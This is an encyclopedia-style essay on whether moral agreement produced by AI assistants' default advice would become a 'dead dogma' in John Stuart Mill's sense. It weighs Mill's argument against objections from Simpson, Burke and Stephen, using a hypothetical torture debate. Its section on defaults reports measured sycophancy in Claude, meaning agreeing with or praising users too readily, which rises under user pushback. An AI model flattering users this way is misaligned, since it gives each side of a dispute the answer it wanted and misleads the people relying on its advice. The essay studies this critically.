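# Mill's dead-dogma argument and moral consensus formed by AI advice

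## AI moral defaults and the agreement they might produce

An AI moral default is the moral answer an AI assistant gives when nobody has instructed it to take a particular view. Assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude run on large language models, programs that learn to continue text by training on huge collections of it. People use these assistants mostly to find information and get work done, but they also ask them moral questions, such as whether to forgive a brother or report a colleague. A general chatbot that answers such a question is acting as a moral advisor, even if its maker didn't design it to be one. Because a few companies supply most of the assistants, many people may be getting much the same moral advice, and they could come to agree as a result.

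The moral views people came to agree on might be true, but there could still be something wrong with how people held them. The English philosopher John Stuart Mill raised this general worry in 1859.

### What counts as a default

If someone types "Is it wrong to hide my divorce from my dying mother?" and adds nothing else, the reply reflects the assistant's default. The reply does not reflect the default if the user first asks for the answer a strict Catholic would give, or if a business that runs the chatbot has given it hidden instructions on the subject. An assistant that lays out two positions and leaves the choice to the user also has a default, and the user may come away thinking that the question is open. Because models generate their words partly at random, the default is the answer that comes out most often.

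To observe models' defaults, Van Nuenen (2026), in *Recognition Without Authorization*, gave four models the text of 11,565 posts from a Reddit relationship-advice forum without asking for any particular style of answer. One post came from a man who had saved for eight years towards a house and resented that his girlfriend, who earned less, could not share the cost. The comment with the most votes called him selfish and told him to break up with her because she deserved better. A model thanked him for sharing his feelings and offered a numbered list of things to reflect on. Across the collection, language that urged or permitted action outnumbered comforting language by about five to one in the human comments, while comforting language outnumbered action language by about four to one in the models' answers. On posts where at least 70% of commenters leaned towards leaving, often because of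 abuse or threats, the models recommended leaving about half as often as people did.

Reddit's voting rewards bluntness, as van Nuenen points out, so the gap partly reflects an unusually severe forum. The four models were chosen partly for their low cost and did not include the strongest models of the time. Still, they came from four different companies, and nobody had told any of them to be gentle.

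A model's default can also be a tendency to favour some values over others. In *Growth First, Care Second?*, Chen, Choi and colleagues (2026) collected 5,728 real dilemmas from Reddit, each with two options, and used a language model to name the value behind each option. For example, moving to a city might stand for fulfilment, and staying in a small town for stability. They then had three models choose between the options without explaining their choices. All three favoured exploration and personal growth over kindness and connection to others when the two conflicted. A user who asks about one job offer or one difficult friend would have no way of noticing this tendency.

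An AI's moral defaults can give way when users push back. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) measured sycophancy, the tendency of an assistant to agree with or praise the user too readily. Claude was sycophantic in 9% of conversations without pushback from the user and in 18% of those with it. Two people on opposite sides of a family quarrel may therefore each get the answer they wanted. This limits how much agreement AI advice could produce about private disputes, where the assistant hears only one side. It matters less for public questions, where most users have no personal account of events to give.

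### Where defaults come from

A developer begins training a model by having it repeatedly predict the next word across much of the written internet and many books, adjusting it to improve its predictions. The text includes sermons, court judgments, advice columns and forum arguments, so the model learns to produce many moral voices, in proportions that nobody deliberately chose. Chen and colleagues note that this text can pass on a society's biases and stereotypes. Van Nuenen stresses instead that advice blended from so many sources lacks the force that any particular community would recognise in proper advice.

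A model fresh from this stage will continue a racist pamphlet about as readily as a sermon, so developers train it further through reinforcement learning from human feedback. Raters compare several answers to the same prompt and mark the ones they prefer. A second model learns to predict those preferences and score new answers, and the developer adjusts the first model to make high-scoring answers more likely. If raters tend to prefer a tactful answer to a harsh one, tact becomes part of the default, even on questions that no rater saw. Chen and colleagues warn that the raters' own values can enter the same way. It is hard to say how much of any given default comes from this feedback. Van Nuenen treats it as one plausible cause of the models' cautious manner, alongside the averaging of the training text and the general design of assistants, and comparing finished models cannot separate the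 three.

Companies also write down how they want their models to behave. Anthropic has a document it calls a constitution, which sets out the broad central aim of making Claude "a good, wise, and virtuous agent". More detailed guidelines, such as those on medical advice, must never conflict with the constitution. A document like this changes a model's answers only when the company uses it in training.

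The work on sycophancy shows one way of doing that. Anthropic found sycophantic behaviour in 25% of conversations about relationships. Its researchers studied how users had pressed Claude in such cases and built artificial scenarios on the same pattern. Claude produced two responses to each scenario, and a separate copy of Claude graded how well they followed the constitution. A model applying a written standard therefore did the job that human raters do in the older method. The next version, Claude Opus 4.7, had half its predecessor's sycophancy rate on relationship guidance. Anthropic cautions that much else changes between versions, so the new training may not account for the whole reduction.

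Few people would object to making an AI model flatter its users less, but the same procedure could change its default position on euthanasia or eating meat. Everyone who used the new version would get the changed advice from the day of its release, whereas a church that revises its teaching has to persuade its priests first.

### How many people ask

OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026), published at the end of September, puts the company's weekly users at 1.2 billion. A month later Google's parent company, Alphabet, announced that the Gemini app had passed 1 billion monthly users, up from 650 million a year earlier, as Rijo reported in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (2026). Adding the two figures would count many people twice, but the small number of companies matters more here than the total number of users. Rijo also cites estimates by the market research firm Comscore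 that ChatGPT received 50% of the prompts Americans sent to seven leading assistants in June 2026, and Gemini 30%. Comscore did not disclose the size of its panels.

About half of American adults never use a chatbot, and about a quarter use one every day, according to *Americans and AI 2026*, a February survey of 5,119 people by the Pew Research Center (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026). Six in ten read the AI summaries that appear above search results, so AI-written answers reach some people who never use chatbots.

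Nobody seems to have counted the moral questions people ask AI. The nearest good figure comes from Anthropic, whose researchers took a random sample of 1 million Claude conversations from March and April 2026 and cut it to about 639,000 so that no user appeared twice. In about 6% of these, according to a classifier, people asked what they should do in their own lives. Health, careers, relationships and money made up 76% of those conversations, and ethics was one of five smaller categories that made up most of the rest.

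Moral advice looks rare partly because the method misses a good deal of it. The researchers put each conversation into one category, by its main topic, so a question about whether to tell a friend that her husband is unfaithful would probably count under relationships. They also left out requests for general opinions, so the 6% includes "Should I report my boss?" but not "Is torture ever justified?" Claude's users are also not typical of the public, as Anthropic acknowledges.

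Other figures are also consistent with a small share of a very large total. *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, a summary from the United Nations University, reports that relationships and personal reflection account for 1.9% of ChatGPT messages. At 2.5 billion messages a day, that is nearly 50 million. Gottfried and colleagues found that one American adult in ten uses chatbots for emotional support, and Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026) puts the figure for adults under 30 at one in five. Asking for advice is ordinary among people who already use chatbots heavily. Of the 121 participants in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), an experiment on how people rely on AI advisors, 45% asked a chatbot about personal decisions or dilemmas at least a few times a week, and 12% never did. But 87% of the participants used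 chatbots for something at least a few times a week, well above the rate in the general population.

These numbers show only that people seek AI advice often enough for it to matter if the advice has an effect. They don't show that anyone changed their mind, and Anthropic says transcripts cannot settle that or whom people would have asked instead. *What happens when everyone asks the same consultant?* raises the fear that developers could build a moral commitment into a model and millions of users could adopt it without having made it themselves.

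### An agreement about torture

An imagined case helps show what could go wrong with such an agreement and what need not. Every major AI assistant tells users that torturing a prisoner is wrong, even if it might yield useful information. People ask about it for school essays, after films, and during arguments with relatives. After some years nearly everyone agrees, and hardly anyone knows a person who would defend torture.

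Then terrorists bomb a railway station and kill several hundred people. The police are holding a man who they believe knows where a second bomb is. Within days a campaign for torture begins. The campaigners argue that the prisoner has forfeited his rights, and that a few hours of pain matter little compared with hundreds of lives. They also claim that a foreign intelligence service used torture to stop an attack last year. That story is false, but few people are able to know that.

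Was the agreement a good one to have had? The answer depends on three properties that are easy to run together.

An agreed view is *correct* if it is true. In this example, that means torturing the prisoner really would be wrong. Philosophers dispute this for extreme emergencies, but we can assume it here. How people arrived at the view makes no difference to its truth, even if they got it from a coin toss.

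The view is *understood* if the people who hold it grasp why torture is wrong well enough to explain it and apply it to new cases. They could say why the prisoner's guilt does not settle the matter, or whether keeping him awake for five days counts as torture, and they would have some reply to the campaigners. The *grounds* of a view are the reasons for it and the answers to objections. Someone who opposes torture only because the assistant opposes it does not grasp these grounds, and adopting a moral view this way is *moral deference*. Even if the assistant explained its reasons at length, the explanation helps only if the user took it in. When most of the people who agree have not grasped the grounds, their agreement is a *shallow consensus*.

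The view is *stable* if most people still hold it after the campaign ends. Stability is not always a virtue, since a person who gives up a view after hearing a sound argument against it has done nothing wrong. The troubling case is a *brittle belief*, which looks firm but gives way to weak or false arguments as well as good ones. A person who switches sides because of the invented story about the foreign service already had a brittle belief, though no one could have known this before the attack.

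A moral view can be correct, defensible by the people who hold it, or lasting without having the other two properties. In the simplest failure, a population holds the correct view about torture but cannot explain why it is correct, and soon abandons it.

The same population, knowing just as little, might also keep its view. People might simply be disgusted by torture, or they might ask the assistant again after each new campaign video and get the same answer. Their view would then be stable without their understanding it, and it may last only as long as the assistants' default does. If that default had been that torture is acceptable when lives are at stake, the same habit of asking again could have kept people just as firmly attached to a wrong view.

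Understanding the arguments for a moral view doesn't guarantee that people will keep it. A law professor who has taught the case against torture for twenty years, and whose daughter was at the station, might sign the petition for torture even though she can still recite every argument and rebut every reply. Fear and grief could lead a whole country of well-informed people to do the same.

Understanding without correctness is stranger, because strictly speaking nobody can understand why torture is permissible if it is not. But in a weaker sense, a society can understand a mistaken view very well. Its members can know the whole case for it, including objections and replies, and defend it better than their opponents defend the truth.

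Even if nearly everyone reached a correct moral view by taking the same answer from a few AI systems, two questions would remain. The first is whether they would understand the view and still hold it after the first serious campaign against it. The second is whether, if they gave it up, the fault would lie in the AI advice or only in the fact that nobody had been arguing about the question.

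## Mill's argument in On Liberty

Mill thought that a true opinion decays when people stop arguing about it, for whatever reason. He made the case in the second chapter of *On Liberty* (1859), a book about how far law and public opinion may restrict what individuals do. Most of the chapter attacks censorship, and an AI assistant that recommends a moral view censors nobody. But in his summary of the chapter, Mill requires both that people be free to contest a true opinion and that somebody actually contest it, "vigorously and earnestly". A country with complete freedom of speech would fail that requirement if nobody wanted to speak against the common view.

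### Where the argument sits in the chapter

Mill divides the chapter by whether the opinion someone wants to silence is true, false or partly true. In *Truth, Discussion, and Free Speech in On Liberty II*, Macleod (2021) reads these as three separate arguments that together cover every opinion a censor might target.

When the silenced opinion is true, people lose the chance to correct an error. Whoever silences it assumes they cannot be wrong, because they decide the question for others without letting them hear the other side. Mill's examples include the Athenian court that put Socrates to death for impiety and corrupting the young, and the Roman emperor Marcus Aurelius, who persecuted Christians from a sincere sense of duty. Mill thought Marcus Aurelius was one of the wisest and kindest rulers in history.

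Mill thought it more common for the accepted opinion and its rival to each contain part of the truth than for one to be true and the other false. In his example, educated people in the eighteenth century admired civilisation and modern science, while Jean-Jacques Rousseau praised the simple life and attacked the hypocrisy of polite society. Mill thought that the admirers were nearer the truth overall, but that Rousseau supplied the part they had left out.

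The dead-dogma argument covers the remaining case, in which the accepted opinion is the whole truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mill's Moral and Political Philosophy* explains why Mill needed it. His other two arguments defend free discussion as a way of reaching true beliefs, so they give no reason to object to a censor who never makes a mistake. If philosopher-kings, like the rulers in Plato's *Republic*, suppressed every false belief and no true one, their subjects would believe only truths, but Mill would still think they had lost something.

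Likewise, if AI assistants' moral answers were all correct, worries about bias or error would disappear, but the dead-dogma argument would be untouched.

The subjects of the philosopher-kings lack knowledge in Mill's demanding sense. As Macleod explains it, a person who knows a truth in this sense can connect it to its grounds and implications, argue against the alternatives and answer objections. Such knowledge is close to what philosophers now call moral understanding. The same standard applies to moral opinions as much as factual ones, because Mill held that moral claims can be true and that evidence bears on them.

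Macleod also points out that Mill sometimes treats free discussion as necessary for this kind of knowledge and sometimes only as helpful. If discussion is necessary, an AI assistant cannot give its users that knowledge just by explaining the accepted view well. If it is only helpful, a good enough explanation might make up for the missing discussion.

### What an undisputed truth loses

Mill makes four claims about people who hold a true opinion that nobody disputes. He supports some of them much better than others.

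Mill argues that people who never hear an opinion disputed lose the grounds for it. He considers the reply that a teacher could explain the grounds, just as geometry students learn the proof of a theorem without ever meeting anyone who denies it. He accepts this for mathematics, where all the argument is on one side. In other subjects, the truth depends on weighing conflicting reasons, and he estimates that in morals and politics three-quarters of the case for a disputed opinion consists of showing why the considerations on the other side are misleading. Someone who has heard only one side therefore lacks most of the case for it.

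The torture example illustrates Mill's point. A person who has never heard the argument about the second bomb can still say that torture causes terrible suffering, but they cannot explain why that makes it wrong even when hundreds of lives are at stake. The campaigners will press them for that explanation.

This claim is close to being true by definition. If the grounds of an opinion include the answers to objections, people who have never met the objections do not have all the grounds. Mill's further idea, that people seldom look for objections unless someone else raises them, needs evidence, and for this he relies on his own impressions. He thought that ninety-nine in a hundred educated men had never put themselves in the position of someone who disagreed with them, and that the weakest part of anyone's defence of an opinion was the reply to opponents.

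Mill also responds to a critic who says that ordinary people don't need to know the objections, so long as some expert can answer them. A defender of AI advice might similarly say that the assistant can produce both the objections and the replies for anyone who asks. Mill answers that even on this view, the experts must hear the objections in their strongest form, and the objectors must have a chance to show that the experts' answers fail. He notes that the Catholic Church divided the work this way, letting trusted clergy read heretical books while ordinary believers needed special permission. He argues that Protestants could not do the same, because they hold each person responsible for choosing a religion. None of this shows that an ordinary person who trusts a well-informed expert is making a mistake. Mill seems to have noticed this gap, since he moves straight on to harms that he thought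 would worry even people who saw nothing wrong with not knowing the grounds for their beliefs.

*They lose the meaning.* The words survive but call up few of the ideas they once did. Mill's evidence is the typical history of a creed. Its founders, their first followers and the people who fight to establish it all feel its full meaning. Then the creed either wins or stops spreading, and the controversy dies down. Later believers inherit it without having chosen it over another, and end up with a few phrases they know by heart. Mill finds the same loss of meaning in proverbs. A man who has repeated a saying all his life may grasp what it means only after a misfortune it could have helped him avoid. Mill admits that in such cases experience teaches things no debate could, but he thinks the man would have understood more if he had heard people who knew what the saying meant argue for and against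 it.

In Mill's account, a creed begins with a generation that fought for it and understood it. If people took a new moral view directly from an AI assistant, there might be no such generation among them, and the view could be a dead dogma from the start.

*The opinion stops affecting character and conduct.* Mill's main example is the Christians of his own day. They believed that the poor are blessed, that they should love their neighbours as themselves, that someone whose cloak is taken should hand over his coat as well, and that to be perfect they should sell everything and give the money to the poor. Mill insists that they were sincere, but he reckons that not one in a thousand judged his own conduct by these rules. They followed the customs of their country, class or religious denomination, and looked to their neighbours to see how far to go in obeying Christ. Anyone who reminded them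 what the rules required would only have made himself unpopular.

Mill argues that the early Christians must have been different from those of his own day, or the religion would never have spread from an obscure sect to the whole Roman empire. That comparison proves little by itself, because people who join a persecuted sect are bound to be more committed than people born into an established church. He makes a better comparison between two sets of doctrines held by the same believers in his own time. The doctrines that set a sect apart, which its members had to defend more often against outsiders, stayed more alive in their minds than the doctrines all Christians shared. Mill wrote that teachers and learners "go to sleep at their post" when there is no enemy in the field. He concedes that the difference has many other causes. One he does not mention is that some of the shared rules, such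 as selling everything one owns, are extraordinarily hard to follow, and people might neglect them however often they debated them.

A society could lose its view of torture in this way without anyone changing their mind. Everyone would still say that torture is wrong, but the police would keep suspects awake for five days at a time and hardly anyone would recognize this as torture.

*The opinion gives way easily.* Mill describes people who teach their creed on authority and discourage questions about it. He says that they can seldom keep discussion out entirely, and that once it gets in, beliefs without conviction behind them "are apt to give way before the slightest semblance of an argument". He also objects to how this happens, because discouraging questions makes it nearly impossible for people to reject the opinion wisely but leaves them free to reject it rashly.

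Any argument that an AI-formed agreement would be fragile needs Mill's claim that undisputed beliefs collapse when challenged, which is the claim he supports least. He gives no example of a belief that collapsed. Mill's next sentence sets the possibility aside and supposes the opposite, that the true opinion stays in the mind as a prejudice immune to argument. He condemns that outcome too, because a rational being should not hold a truth as a superstition. Later he describes dead creeds that harden the mind and keep out any fresh conviction. When he sums up the chapter, he mentions that undisputed beliefs lose their grounds, meaning and influence on conduct, but not that they collapse.

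Mill thought a dead dogma might be either very easy or very hard to dislodge, and he did not say what determines which. He did not need to, since either outcome would show that something was wrong with how people held the opinion. But anyone who wants to know whether an agreement will last needs an answer.

### Hearing it from people who believe it

Mill says that students must hear opposing arguments from people who believe them and do their utmost to defend them. He doesn't think it is enough for a teacher to present the arguments in class along with the answers. He argues that a teacher who rejects a view will tend to present it in a weaker form than its supporters would, and that a student who never feels the full force of an objection will not really grasp the part of the truth that answers it.

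Mill prefers sincere opponents, but he soon adds that where an important truth has none, it is indispensable to imagine some and give them the strongest arguments a skilful devil's advocate could invent. The term comes from the Catholic Church, which, as Mill notes earlier in the chapter, would not declare anyone a saint until it had heard everything that could be said against them. A devil's advocate need not believe the case they make, so on Mill's account an AI system could play the part.

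### Whether truth needs error to survive

Mill's argument seems to have an absurd consequence, which he raises himself in a series of indignant questions. If people understand a truth only while others deny it, then some people must go on believing falsehoods forever so that the rest can understand what is true, and persuading the last opponent would destroy that understanding. Mill rejects this consequence, replying, "I affirm no such thing."

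Mill says that as humanity improves, people will stop disputing more and more questions, and that human well-being can almost be measured by the number and importance of the truths that nobody contests. He calls this narrowing of opinion inevitable and indispensable, and considers it good when the opinions are true but dangerous when they are false. Even when people agree on a truth, they no longer have to explain it to opponents or defend it against them. Mill regards this as a serious drawback, but a smaller one than the benefit of everyone's recognising the truth.

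On that reply alone, Mill would count a correct moral agreement that came from AI advice as a gain with a drawback. But he also cared how people came to agree. In the following chapter of *On Liberty*, he says that until people are much better at seeing all sides of the truth, unity of opinion is undesirable unless it results from "the fullest and freest comparison of opposite opinions" (quoted in Turner, *Introduction*, 2021). An agreement that spread because millions of people asked for advice and took it would not meet this condition, unless the assistants led their users through such a comparison.

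To reduce the drawbacks of agreement, Mill wants teachers to devise a substitute for the lost opponents, one that makes the difficulties of a question as vivid to a student as if they came from "a dissentient champion, eager for his conversion". Mill thinks that earlier ages had such devices and that his own has lost them.

Mill thought the best substitute for real opponents was the questioning in Plato's dialogues. Socrates asks someone what courage or justice is, draws out the consequences of the answer, and shows that they conflict with other things the person believes. After a few attempts the person has to admit that they had no clear meaning for a word they use every day. Mill valued this because people who discover their own ignorance can then work towards a stable belief, based on a clear grasp of what a doctrine means and of the evidence for it. This remark is the nearest he comes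 to explaining how understanding might make a belief last.

The formal debates of medieval universities served a similar purpose. A student had to support his own opinion and refute the opposing one, so he had to understand both. Mill thought these debates much inferior to Socratic questioning, because the students took their premises from authority, but he rated them above anything in the schools of his day. Some researchers now hope AI could serve the same purpose. In *Can Generative AI help people navigate Radical Moral Disagreements?*, Hohnen-Ford, Chen and colleagues (2026) cite Mill's warning about dead dogma as a reason for building a chatbot that argues against its user's moral view.

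### The argument applied to AI advice

Mill was writing about creeds that parents handed down and public opinion protected. To reach a conclusion about AI, his argument needs some additions. Written out in full, it has five premises:

1. AI advice makes many people's moral views alike.
2. People hold those views without grasping the grounds or meeting opposing arguments.
3. Views held in this way are brittle.
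4. Brittle individual views make a fragile collective agreement.
5. Pressures strong enough to test the agreement will come.

If all five premises are true, a moral agreement formed by AI advice would probably break down eventually, even if the view was correct. The conclusion is less certain than any single premise. Someone who gave each premise an 80% chance of being true, assuming the ones before it, should give all five together only about a 33% chance. If one of them is false, the agreement might still fail for a reason Mill never considered.

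Mill supplies the third premise and parts of the second and fifth. The first and fourth are new.

Mill observed that people who distrust their own judgement rely on that of "the world", by which they mean their own party, church or social class. The accident of birth that made a man an Anglican in London would have made him a Buddhist in Peking. This deference kept humanity divided because people deferred to different groups. By contrast, a handful of AI systems could give members of many parties and churches the same adviser. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) found that short conversations could move people's moral values in a chosen direction and that the change persisted. However, views would become more alike only if the chatbots pushed in the same direction, and van Nuenen cites earlier work with Sachdeva in which different models often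 gave conflicting judgements about everyday dilemmas.

Mill supports the second premise by arguing that people who never meet opponents of their views do not grasp the grounds for those views. Whether people who take AI advice are in that position is a question about people today. In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett distinguish between users who are convinced by a model's reasons and users who simply defer to it. They suggest that being convinced by reasons can help a person grow morally and intellectually, while simply deferring can prevent or even reverse that growth. If most users are convinced by the reasons, the second premise is doubtful. But *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) reports that people followed a chatbot's moral advice whether or not it gave reasons. An assistant that volunteered objections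 to its own view would also weaken the premise, though Mill would complain that it was a teacher presenting arguments it did not believe.

The third premise is Mill's claim that undisputed opinions give way easily, which he barely supports. If it is false, the agreement could be stable even if people don't understand what they agree on, and Mill would still call it a dead dogma.

The fourth premise needs stating because Mill moves from the mind of a single believer to the fate of a whole creed without treating them as separate questions. The same degree of individual weakness can produce very different results in a population. Suppose that during a particular campaign, each of a million people has a 10% chance of giving up the view that torture is wrong. If they decide independently, about 100,000 will change sides and the consensus will survive with some losses. If they all follow the advice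 of a single assistant, and that advice has a 10% chance of changing, each person is just as likely to change sides, but either everyone will or nobody will.

Relying on one system is not always worse. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) studied the use of a single algorithm for every decision in a field, such as hiring, and concluded that many of the usual objections fail. They did find that using several algorithms has an informational advantage, provided that the single algorithm is no better than each of the alternatives.

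Mill offers some initial support for the fifth premise when he says that discussion can seldom be shut out for good. He had in mind a believer hearing an objection for the first time. To test a whole society's agreement, the pressure would have to reach a large share of its members and be strong enough to move them, as the campaign after the station bombing was. AI could supply such pressure. If a short conversation with a chatbot can change a person's moral values in whatever direction its designer chooses, people can use chatbots to break up an agreement as well as to spread one.

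## Objections to Mill: whether a belief needs opponents

How much a good AI advisor could do for its users' moral beliefs depends partly on whether Mill was right that beliefs need opponents. Several writers, one of whom wrote before Mill, have given reasons to think he asked for too much.

### Keeping a belief alive without conflict

Robert Mark Simpson, a philosopher at University College London, thinks Mill exaggerated. His paper *‘Lost, Enfeebled, and Deprived of Its Vital Effect’* (2021) takes its title from Mill's summary of what happens to undisputed beliefs. Simpson presented it in *Mill on Freedom of Speech* (2021), a symposium with the philosopher Nishi Shah.

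Simpson reads Mill as arguing that people should hold their attitudes in an active, living way, because attitudes held dogmatically or out of unthinking conformity are bad for them. On this reading, attitudes stay alive only if people experience conflict over them and are open to it, so society should give priority to personal liberties, which make such conflict possible. Simpson rejects the claim that attitudes need conflict to stay alive. He describes one kind of vitality that does not rely on conflict, which is enough to show that a belief can stay alive without opponents. This doesn't show that conflict is useless, and conflict may still be the most common way for a belief to stay alive.

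Some beliefs fit Simpson's conclusion. Suppose a hospice nurse believes that nobody should die alone. No colleague disagrees, and she has never read an argument against it. But she sits with dying patients, and she has had to decide whether the rule covers a man who is unconscious, or one who asks her to leave. She knows what her belief means, and it governs what she does.

A defender of Mill could reply that the caregiver has met plenty of conflict, between her belief and her own tiredness, or between the needs of one patient and those of another ringing from the next room. That is true, but it leaves Mill's claim much weaker. If every practical difficulty counts as conflict, the claim is little more than that people must think about what they believe, and a belief can get all the conflict it needs without an opponent. Mill came close to conceding this when he said that a misfortune can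 teach a man the meaning of a proverb.

Shah defends Mill on different ground. He takes Mill's central point to be that silencing people undermines itself, because it destroys the basis on which the censor acted. Shah thinks readers miss the force of this when they assume that one can finish justifying a belief. If one can't, believers have to stay open to objections however many they have already answered. Jacobson's *A Defense of Mill’s Argument for the “Practical Inseparability” of the Liberties of Conscience* (2021) likewise argues that people can justify the beliefs in a creed only where society tolerates every opinion.

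Both arguments require that people be free to object, but not that anyone does. Mill wrote in *On Liberty* that our best-founded beliefs rest on "a standing invitation to the whole world to prove them unfounded", and an invitation can stand for years without anyone accepting it. A lack of objections is some evidence for a belief, but only if objections would have been heard. Similarly, if an assistant tells someone that there is no good case for torture, its answer is evidence of that only if it would have mentioned a good case had there been one.

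### Burke on prejudice

The politician Edmund Burke praised something very like a dead dogma 69 years before Mill condemned it. In *Reflections on the Revolution in France* (1790), he boasted that the English cherished their old prejudices, all the more the longer they had lasted. By a prejudice he meant an opinion people absorb from custom before examining it, not hostility towards a group.

Burke's *Prudential Statecraft and the True Social Contract* reprints a passage in which he defends prejudice. He suspects that each person's "private stock of reason" is small, so people do better to draw on what nations have learned over centuries. He adds that prejudice "is of ready application in the emergency", whereas a person without it may hesitate, sceptical and puzzled. Prejudice also, in his view, makes virtue a habit instead of a series of unconnected acts.

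The torture example partly supports him. In the week after the station bombing, a policeman who has always found torture unthinkable will probably refuse the order before he has time to reason about it. A colleague who knows both sides of the debate may still be weighing them when the interrogation starts.

Burke still saw a role for reasons. He admired thinkers who looked for the hidden wisdom in a common prejudice and then kept the prejudice "with the reason involved", because he thought a bare reason moves nobody to act and does not last. He therefore believed that feeling and habit connect a belief to conduct, whereas Mill believed that discussion does.

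Mill's best reply is that a wrong prejudice is just as ready in an emergency as a right one. A planter's son who grew up giving orders to slaves had firm habits too. Burke speaks of "just prejudice", so he needs some way to pick out the just ones, and in this passage he offers the search for hidden wisdom. But he adds that the searchers "seldom fail" to find it, so nearly every prejudice would pass this test, and it does little to separate the just from the unjust.

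In practice Burke was stricter. Francis Canavan points out in the foreword to *Select Works of Edmund Burke, vol. 2* that Burke denounced both the Protestant Ascendancy in Ireland, under which a Protestant minority ruled a Catholic country, and Warren Hastings's conduct in India as violations of natural law. But anyone who calls a long-standing arrangement unjust is relying on reasons that did not come from the arrangement.

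Moral advice from an AI assistant differs from the inherited wisdom Burke valued, even though developers train models on centuries of writing. Burke trusted old customs partly because moral changes can take a long time to show their real effects, and an AI moral default may be only a few months old. A prejudice in his sense also becomes part of the person who has it, whereas someone who consults an assistant about every moral problem is forming a habit of asking.

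### Stephen on counting heads

The lawyer James Fitzjames Stephen, who had once thought of himself as Mill's disciple, wrote a book-length attack on Mill, *Liberty, Equality, Fraternity* (1873). The book cites Mill about 125 times, according to Dalaqua's *Conflict, Socialism, and Democracy in Mill*.

Stephen thought Mill naively expected discussion to replace compulsion. He argued that parliamentary government is a milder form of compulsion, in which people agree to test their strength "by counting heads instead of breaking heads". The minority gives way because it has learned that it is a minority, not because anyone has convinced it that it was wrong. He called persuasion itself "a kind of force". If Stephen was right, people who heard a moral view disputed might learn very little about its grounds, and would mainly find out which side had more supporters.

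Dalaqua answers the charge of naivety by showing that Mill never expected conflict to end. Mill predicted that even communists who had abolished private property would still compete for reputation and power. He thought their quarrels would do far less harm than "a delusive unanimity" in which everyone submitted to the majority. But this does not answer Stephen's doubt about the value of argument, because people can quarrel forever without learning anything.

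Mill has a better answer to that doubt in *On Liberty*, where he admits that free discussion often makes committed partisans more partisan but says it benefits calmer bystanders. Stephen was describing how a debate affects the people taking part, whereas Mill was relying on its effect on the audience. A private conversation with a chatbot has no audience, so a user who argues with it has to be both the partisan and the bystander.

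Stephen also thought that habitual disapproval holds moral views in place. *Stephen's Critique of Mill's Idea of Liberty*, Stuart Warner's foreword to the 1993 Liberty Fund edition of the book, quotes him as saying that the essence of morality is "the custom of looking upon certain courses of conduct with aversion". He believed that fear of what the neighbours will think prevents far more wrongdoing than criminal law does. On this account, a moral belief that nobody disputes would be very strong, because everybody would disapprove of the same things.

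*Mr. Stephen on Liberty, Equality, Fraternity*, a review in The Spectator in June 1873, replied that Stephen had overlooked the difference between a conventional moral conviction and a real one. The reviewer thought compulsion was at its worst where it interferes with conscience and risks producing the conventional kind. But the reviewer also saw a benefit in settled agreement. When nearly everyone's conscience condemns theft and murder, and the law stops people from feeling free to commit them, people can turn to harder moral questions, which they might never reach if they had to keep arguing about murder.

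Mill did not want people to stop disapproving of each other. Lang (2018) points out in *Free Speech and Liberal Community* that Mill expected people who lived foolishly to meet with dislike, pity and even contempt, and thought they had to put up with it.

A chatbot cannot shun anyone, and van Nuenen found that models comfort people where human commenters would urge them to act. If Stephen was right that morality is sustained mainly by social disapproval, a view that people took from an AI would lack that support until they began to disapprove of one another for departing from it.

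### Opponents who argue in bad faith

Engaging with some opponents may not help keep a true belief alive. Cardiff University's *Mill and Ideal Theory* (2021), an essay written during the Covid-19 pandemic, describes an imaginary man called John who thinks masks and social distancing are necessary. He knows that some people disagree but has never looked at their reasons, and Mill would tell him to do so. The essay challenges Mill to explain why anyone must engage with anti-vaccination campaigners to stop the belief that vaccines are safe from becoming a dead dogma. Many people in such debates seem to have no interest in reaching agreement, and use the debates to push a political agenda.

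Cardiff University's essay suggests that Mill's advice makes sense as ideal theory, the study of what principles people should live by, assuming everyone will follow them. Engaging with people who argue in good faith, support their claims with evidence and keep an open mind should bring the benefits Mill promised, but it is unclear why engaging with people who don't would do so.

Mill has a partial defence, because he preferred sincere opponents and so was not recommending a campaigner who does not care whether his claims are true. But sincerity cannot be all that matters, because Mill also accepted a devil's advocate. When John answers an objection well, a sincere opponent or a good devil's advocate drops it or improves it, whereas the bad-faith campaigner repeats it the next day to a different audience.

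Vaccines also show how a belief can meet objections without opponents. Mill held that even in natural science, people must show why rival explanations of the same facts are wrong, and medical researchers design their experiments to do this. For example, someone might object that vaccinated people stayed well only because they were healthier to begin with, so researchers decide at random who gets the vaccine and who gets a dummy injection. If John has never heard how such a trial works, he lacks some of the grounds for believing that vaccines are safe, but a doctor could explain them in ten minutes.

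Ignoring bad-faith opponents is still risky, because their claims reach people who are sincerely worried. A parent who hears a false rumour about a vaccine needs an answer, whoever started the rumour. In the torture example, the campaigners' invented story about a foreign intelligence service raises the same problem. Understanding why torture is wrong would not show anyone that the story was false, but it could help them see that the story would not settle the question if it were true, since torture might be wrong even when it works.

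### People who have never heard slavery defended

Almost everyone in Britain today believes that slavery is wrong, and most of them have never heard anyone seriously defend it, though they may know that people once did. Mill's argument implies that their belief is a dead dogma, yet it seems to be one of the soundest moral beliefs they have.

Mill's first claim was that people whose belief has no opponents forget the reasons for it. But most people who think slavery is wrong could give good reasons. Slavery treats a person as a thing to buy and sell, it lets a master take children from their parents, and it depends on violence. They probably could not say how abolitionists answered slavery's defenders, some of whom argued that masters looked after their workers in sickness and old age while factory owners dismissed theirs. But they could work out an answer, because feeding a man obviously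 does not entitle anyone to sell his children. Mill wrote as if people must already have heard the replies to objections, but someone who understands the main reasons well can often produce the replies when needed.

A harder case does expose a gap in many people's grounds for believing that slavery is wrong. Suppose a man offers to sell himself into slavery for life to pay for his daughter's operation. Nobody is forcing him, and the buyer promises to be kind. Mill thought the law should refuse to recognise such a contract. Many people who are certain that slavery is wrong would struggle to explain what is wrong with this sale, because the reasons they had in mind were cruelty and force. But a question is enough to reveal this gap, and the person who asks it need not approve of slavery.

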